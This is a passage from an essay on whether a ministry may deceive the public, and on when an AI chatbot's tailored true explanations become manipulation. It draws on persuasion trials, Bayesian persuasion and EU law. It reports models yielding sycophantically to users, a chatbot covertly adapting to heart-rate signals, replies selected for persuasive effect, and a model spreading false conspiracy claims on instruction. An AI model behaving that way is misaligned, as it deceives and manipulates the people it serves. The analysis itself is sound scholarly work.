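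So the ministry has to win people's attention again for each new claim. Suppose it offers five explanations in a year and 10% of the population takes up each one. If the same people come every time, 90% hear none of them. If a new random 10% comes each time, about 41% hear at least one, but the average is still only half an explanation per person.

### Suppose five million people believe it

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose 5 million people believe a false claim and 10% of them have a conversation about it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that 23.1% of believers crossed the midpoint of the scale after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted about something else. If the same rates hold here, the number who change sides because of the conversation is

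5,000,000 × 0.10 × (0.231 − 0.015) = 108,000.

Changing only the reach gives:

| Share who have the conversation | Where the share comes from | Change sides | Share of all believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Conversations per campaign text | about 13,000 | 0.3% |
| 10% | Assumed | 108,000 | 2.2% |
| 66% | Chatbot use in the Chinese trial | about 713,000 | 14.3% |
| 100% | Everyone | 1,080,000 | 21.6% |

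Raising the reply rate from the campaign's level to the school trial's multiplies the result by 55. Even a chatbot that convinced everyone it talked to would raise the result less than fivefold. But even if everyone took part, about 3.8 million people would still not cross the midpoint.

A less persuasive message can change more minds than chatbot conversations if it reaches enough people. An honest broadcast that reached 60% of the believers and worked only a quarter as well would change 162,000 minds, 50% more than the chatbot does at 10%. The broadcast would also take less of people's time. At about eight minutes each, 500,000 conversations take some 67,000 hours, or 37 minutes for each person who changes their mind.

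To justify the lie, the ruler has to show that a false broadcast would do better than a true one, with a chatbot available to anyone who wants to know more. It isn't enough to say that the lie will reach millions whom no chatbot can reach, because that compares a broadcast with a conversation, and a true broadcast would reach the same millions.

### Who stays away?

The calculation assumes that the people who have the conversation are typical believers. Suppose half of believers are open-minded and half are stubborn, and the conversation changes the minds of 38% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. The average is still 21.6%. If only open-minded people accept the invitation, 500,000 conversations change 190,000 minds, but if only stubborn people accept, perhaps because they enjoy an argument, the number is 26,000. If volunteers are more open-minded than other believers, early success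 with them would be a poor guide to what happens when the ministry tries to reach everyone else.

The people in the trials had chosen to join a paid survey panel. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the researchers also excluded 483 of the 2,082 people who started, almost a quarter, because they were using mobile devices. Participants also had to write about their belief coherently enough to pass a quality check. These are sensible rules for an experiment, but a ministry that contacts people by text message will mostly reach people on phones, some of whom write very little.

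Conspiracy believers may not avoid AI in particular. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference in trust in generative AI between people who described a conspiracy theory and those who didn't. But everyone they compared had joined the survey panel, so the finding leaves out people whose distrust keeps them from answering surveys.

A ruler who defends lying is probably thinking of the people who are hardest to bring into a conversation, and they stay away for different reasons. A woman who ignores the ministry's chatbot because the ministry once lied to her will still hear a lie it broadcasts, but she has the same reason to disbelieve it. A conversation with a doctor she trusts would be better for her than another lie. A parent with two jobs may have no time for a chatbot but still be willing to read a short, true message with the address of a clinic.

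The ruler has a better case for deceiving people who are indifferent. Suppose a man would get vaccinated if the radio told him that this winter's flu kills one person in ten. The true figure, one in a thousand, doesn't persuade him, and he isn't interested enough to have the discussion that a tailored explanation requires. The existing trials don't show how many people are like him, because such people are unlikely to sign up.

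## When does tailoring a true explanation become manipulation?

A listener can form a false belief from only true statements, or accept a true belief only because someone exploited her fears. A ministry that stopped lying but steered people in these ways would have found only a poor substitute for deception. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about the details of this definition, and which kinds of tailoring are acceptable depends on those details.

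### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of digital technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. They mean influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision (quoted in Klenk, *(Online) Manipulation*). This separates manipulation from coercion, which happens in the open, as when a man hands over his wallet at gunpoint and knows why he is doing it.

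Klenk replies that some manipulation is open too. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Nothing about this is hidden from her. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer notices. This second objection is weaker, because we can say the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. The father's example is harder to answer. Defenders of the view can say he merely gave his daughter a bad reason, but many people would still call him manipulative.

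In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) calls an action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect this capacity. The father's guilt trip plausibly qualifies. The word "sufficiently" makes the first definition hard to apply, since someone who shouts "Fire!" doesn't invite much reflection, and people don't object to that.

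On Klenk's own account, which *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls the indifference view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk extends this view to systems that have no intentions, so a recommender system that picks the next video because it will keep people watching is manipulative, whatever its designers had in mind. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because those arguments win votes is also manipulative.

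Much of ordinary life counts as manipulation on Klenk's account, including most selling and some of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. Anyone who uses his account to criticize a ministry must therefore also argue that the ministry's manipulation is wrong.

### Applying them to tailoring

Here is how the accounts apply to the four kinds of tailoring, assuming that every statement is true.

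| Kind of tailoring | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reflection? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the doubt a person has stated | No, if she knows who runs the system and why | No | No, if the system picks the answer because it bears on her doubt |
| Adjusting difficulty or language | Rarely | No, it usually helps her to reflect | No, unless the simpler version was chosen for hiding a problem |
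| Choosing which true points to stress | Yes, if she can't tell that the system left something out | Yes, if the missing point would have changed her mind | Yes, if the system picks whatever it predicts will persuade her |
| Matching her personality or demographics | Usually, since she rarely knows about the profile | Depends on the text | Usually |

The accounts differ most on the third row. For example, the system might tell the self-employed plumber about the working days he would lose to the disease because he asked how catching it would affect him, or because a model predicted that mentioning them would get plumbers into the clinic. He reads the same true sentence in both cases and can reflect on it equally well, but on the indifference view only the second case is manipulation.

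That distinction matters for AI because developers can select replies directly for their effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by having a second model pick the draft it predicted would be most persuasive. On the indifference view, this is manipulation even when the chosen reply is accurate. A ministry doesn't need to work this way, since Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss of effect when they instructed their chatbot only to inform.

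The fourth row shows a weakness of the hidden-influence view. If matching is manipulative because it is hidden, the pop-up warning that Carrella and colleagues tested should have removed the manipulation. But the matched adverts kept their advantage despite the warning, so telling people about an influence doesn't always enable them to resist it.

### A prosecutor who never lies

Economists have shown how far a speaker can steer someone with accurate reports. In the best-known example, from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which experts to call, but he must report the results truthfully, and the judge knows how he chose them.

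With no evidence, she acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Report | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

Half of the defendants in the first row are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts 60 of the 100. If the prosecutor made the investigation any less discriminating, the guilty share of that row would fall below half and she would acquit them all. In general, the largest share of defendants he can get convicted is the prior probability of guilt divided by the probability the judge's standard requires, here 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

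The judge believes nothing false about the odds. But she convicts 30 innocent people, and she would have made the same number of mistakes by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone, so the investigation helped only the prosecutor. A judge who took his reports at face value would do even worse, because the prosecutor could then report guilt every time.

A health ministry could do the same by funding a study too short to detect the harm people fear, then reporting the result accurately. Unlike the earlier examples of misleading truths, which involved picking from existing studies, here the speaker steers people by deciding what anyone will find out, and he can disclose every result he has.

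### One message for two people, or one each

Tailoring gives the speaker more influence over listeners. Suppose a ministry wants two people, Ana and Ben, to act on every claim in a series, whether or not it is true. Everyone knows that 30% of the claims are true. Ana acts on a claim if she is at least 50% confident that it is true, and Ben if he is at least 75% confident.

If Ana and Ben hear the same report, the ministry has to choose between persuading Ana more often and persuading both of them less often. If its favourable reports cover 30 false claims for every 30 true ones, they persuade only Ana, 60% of the time. To persuade Ben as well, they can cover only ten false claims for every 30 true ones. They then persuade both people 40% of the time, or 0.8 people per claim on average, and no other public rule does better.

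With private reports, the ministry can send Ana the weaker evidence and Ben the stronger.

| What the ministry does | Ana acts | Ben acts | People who act, per claim | Of these, on a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth to both | 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sends the best public report | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sends each a private report | 60% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Public and private steering both persuade Ana and Ben every time the claim is true. The whole gain from steering them privately, 0.2 more people persuaded per claim, comes from persuading Ana of things that are false. When she heard the same report as Ben, his higher standard protected her.

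This result depends on several assumptions. The ministry commits in advance to a rule for what it will report and can't break it once the results come in. Ana and Ben know the rule and apply Bayes' theorem correctly. They don't tell each other what the ministry reported to them, and neither cares what the other does. The ministry also knows their thresholds.

Commitment is often the least realistic of these for a human speaker, but it may be fairly realistic for a chatbot, since a deployed system applies the same instructions in every conversation until someone changes them. Knowing each person's threshold is much harder. The small gains in the microtargeting trials suggest that present systems are far from able to do what the ministry does in the example. The example shows that private truths can do something public truths can't, but not how often anyone manages it.

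### Giving in to the user

An explainer can also go wrong by deferring to the listener. Language models tend to agree with their users, and a profile gives them more to agree with. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with and without invented user profiles that listed traits such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared each pair of replies. If the profile made no difference, the personalized reply should have been rated higher on any given quality about 50% of the time.

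When users asked for personal advice, the personalized replies were usually warmer and more hedged, but they also challenged users more. The personalized reply accepted the user's framing more readily than the other reply in only 27% of pairs. When users asked who was to blame in a quarrel, personalization did not consistently change how the models assigned responsibility.

The effect was reversed in debates, where the model first defended a position and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed with it. In about 70% of pairs, the reply to the user with a profile was more open to the user's opinion. In a check on one model, a few demographic facts were enough to produce this effect, but adding irrelevant text did not.

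Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend its position through ten rounds of objections from an AI playing the user. The defender switched sides significantly more often when the objections were built around invented personal experience, but not when it was given a profile. In a similar test about advice, such objections made the model more likely to go along with what the user wanted at the moment, at the expense of the user's long-term goal.

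A vaccine explainer would mostly give advice on a factual question. This is the more reassuring case, because personalization didn't systematically make the models more likely to give in on factual exam questions. But a parent who argues can turn advice into a debate, and many doubters argue from personal experience. The explainer should take a bad reaction in the family seriously as evidence, but it shouldn't drop a well-supported claim because the objection is moving. These results come from simulated users and an AI judge, and being "more open" to an opinion may sometimes be just politeness.

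Under the indifference view, manipulation can look like kindness. Suppose an anxious man wants to hear that he is right to wait, and the system tells him so because agreement pleases him. That would count as manipulation, even though he got the answer he wanted, because the system chose its words without regard to his reasons.

### Adapting to a heartbeat

Physical signals such as heart rate can reveal more than a person means to share. *Sensed but Not Told* reports an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned that the chatbot was using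 their measurements only halfway through the experiment.

Before they knew, they rated the chatbot with the signals 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the one without them 2.33. Across all the conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. The average difference in attitude was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 1.07.

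With only 24 people, these figures are very uncertain. *Sensed but Not Told* also can't show that reading people's bodies caused the results, because the chatbot with the signals had extra instructions too. That chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, but the study didn't test whether it would have done the same with a stranger's heart rate.

After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the gap in attitudes did not clearly change. Disclosure always came in the second half of the session, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the drop in the persuasiveness gap. One participant reported knowing that the chatbot was using the signals but not being able to tell how. A notice at the start would therefore leave much of the influence hidden in the sense Susser and colleagues describe.

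If an explainer does use bodily signals, *Sensed but Not Told* recommends a visible indicator while it does so, a setting that turns the adaptation off, and a log of the signals the model received.

### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

Personalization might also cause harm slowly, by making people feel close to a system and depend on it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and a third had no information about them.

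People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but equally so with all three versions. Personalization did not make people accept more of the impossible suggestions the chatbot made to test over-reliance. After the first conversation, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalized versions than from the third, though the gap narrowed over the week, most clearly for the version with the survey.

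The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster among those whose chatbot remembered them than among those whose chatbot did not. They seem not to have noticed, since they reported no more disclosure than the others. The finding was exploratory and the difference was small, but it matters because a chatbot that keeps learning about people can increasingly tailor what it tells them.

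By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. This is a reason for concern about any explainer that people use often, tailored or not, because friends and experts could tell them when the explainer is wrong. The study was too short to show what happens over years.

### Could the ministry announce what it is doing?

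Policies of this kind pass an old test, called publicity, if they could be openly stated to everyone they affect without defeating themselves. Kant proposed the test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Sidgwick's exceptions to the rule against lying fail this test because they are meant to be secret.

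Some tailoring is acceptable because it still works when people are told about it. A health ministry can announce that its vaccine chatbot will ask what worries you and give you the evidence on that point, including any evidence against the vaccine. But it can't announce that the chatbot leaves out the risk of an allergic reaction for people who are likely to be frightened by it, because nervous people would then ask about allergies.

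But the ministry that sends Ana and Ben private reports also passes the publicity test, at least on a narrow reading, because its rule works even though they already know it. Kant noted that a principle can pass this test and still be unjust, since someone with enough power doesn't need to hide what he is doing.

Bok's question is more demanding, because she asks how reasonable people would respond to the justification. Ana would have good grounds to object. Under the private rule, she acts on 30 false claims in every 100. She would make just as many mistakes by ignoring the ministry, since she would miss the 30 true claims. If she heard the same report as Ben, she would make only 10. To justify the private rule to her, the ministry would have to explain why she should get worse evidence than Ben because she is easier to convince.

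### What is lost when everyone hears something different?

People can compare what they heard in a broadcast, a safeguard that private conversations lack. Suppose the ministry recommends 30 false claims to Ana and ten of those same claims to Ben. It also recommends every true claim to Ben. Any claim it recommends to Ana but not to Ben must therefore be false, and the two can identify these claims in one phone call. That leaves Ana with the 40 claims the ministry also recommended to Ben, and the ministry's average falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

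It can't avoid this by choosing the false claims differently. Once two people share everything they have heard, they have in effect received one public report, and the best public report wins 0.8.

Friends rarely compare their chatbot conversations, and those who did would find different wording even if the system were honest. Journalists and opposition politicians can rebut a speech that everyone heard, but they can't easily rebut ten million conversations they haven't seen. A minister can also more easily deny a promise made in private.

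People also lose common knowledge when explanations are personalized. Everyone who watches a national broadcast knows that the others are watching too. Depositors in a bank run needed that knowledge, and so do people who will follow a request only if they expect others to, such as a request to buy no more masks than they need.

### Restoring the checks

A ministry could try to get these benefits back while still tailoring its explanations. It could publish a core text that every conversation must agree with, tell people how the system tailors its answers, keep logs, and let outsiders test whether different people get consistent answers.

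A core text works well if it is specific. When it states everything the ministry has found, private messages can't add or hide anything that matters, so Ana and Ben act only on true claims and the average is 0.6. If the core text contains only the best public report, the average is 0.8, and private messages still can't raise it. But a core text that says only "we follow the science" lets the ministry raise the average to 1.0. A core text also restores some common knowledge if people know that the others have seen it.

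Disclosing the rule only partly limits the ministry's ability to persuade. If Ana and Ben believed every favourable report, the ministry could persuade both of them every time, for an average of 2.0 people. Telling them the rule lowers the average to 1.0, because they start to discount what they hear. Disclosure can't lower it further, because the 1.0 figure for private reports already assumes that they know the rule.

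Logs and audits allow answers to be compared across a population, as the phone call did for Ana. Outsiders could pose as different users, ask the same question and compare the answers, much as in the ChatGPT audit, which used questions about the election. In the example, Ana's and Ben's reports disagree on 20% of claims, so an auditor who checked ten unrelated claims would have an 89% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the auditor publishes the mismatch before people act, the ministry is back to 0.8. Publishing it later can only help to punish the ministry and warn people for next time.

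The auditor should compare the conclusions, stated confidence and serious risks given to different users. Wording and examples are supposed to differ. Some of the advice may differ too, as when the system sends a man with severe allergies to a doctor, but the ministry should have a reason it would be willing to publish for each such difference. Logs of private health conversations create their own risk, which is one argument for relying on test users where possible.

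Explanations can be consistent across readers and still be inaccurate. The best public report misleads Ana and Ben equally, 0.2 times per claim, so an audit that checked only for mismatches would find no problems. Someone also has to check the core text against all the evidence, including the studies the ministry chose not to run.

### What developers and the law require

The leading developers have written rules against much of this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules partly overlap with all three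 accounts of manipulation.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that by default models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Models also should not steer users towards an agenda of their own through selective emphasis. They may write general political arguments, but not content meant to manipulate the views of specific individuals or demographic groups.

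Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used many false claims to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. The rules also apply only to the model, not to the ministry that deploys it. A chatbot given only the favourable studies can follow every rule about honesty and still pass on a misleading selection, because it has no information about the studies left out.

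Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers two parts of the problem. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended these effects. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

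Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers political advertising. Online political adverts may use personal data for targeting only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to this use. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions. Those who target adverts must keep records of their methods and explain the main targeting parameters to the people who see the adverts. The regulation also provides for a public European repository of online political adverts. Together, these rules require something close to disclosed tailoring, logs and a public record.

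However, official information from public authorities generally falls outside the regulation unless it is designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm. A ministry that used carefully chosen truths to steer people towards a safe vaccine would probably break neither law, although defenders of the noble lie have exactly this case in mind.
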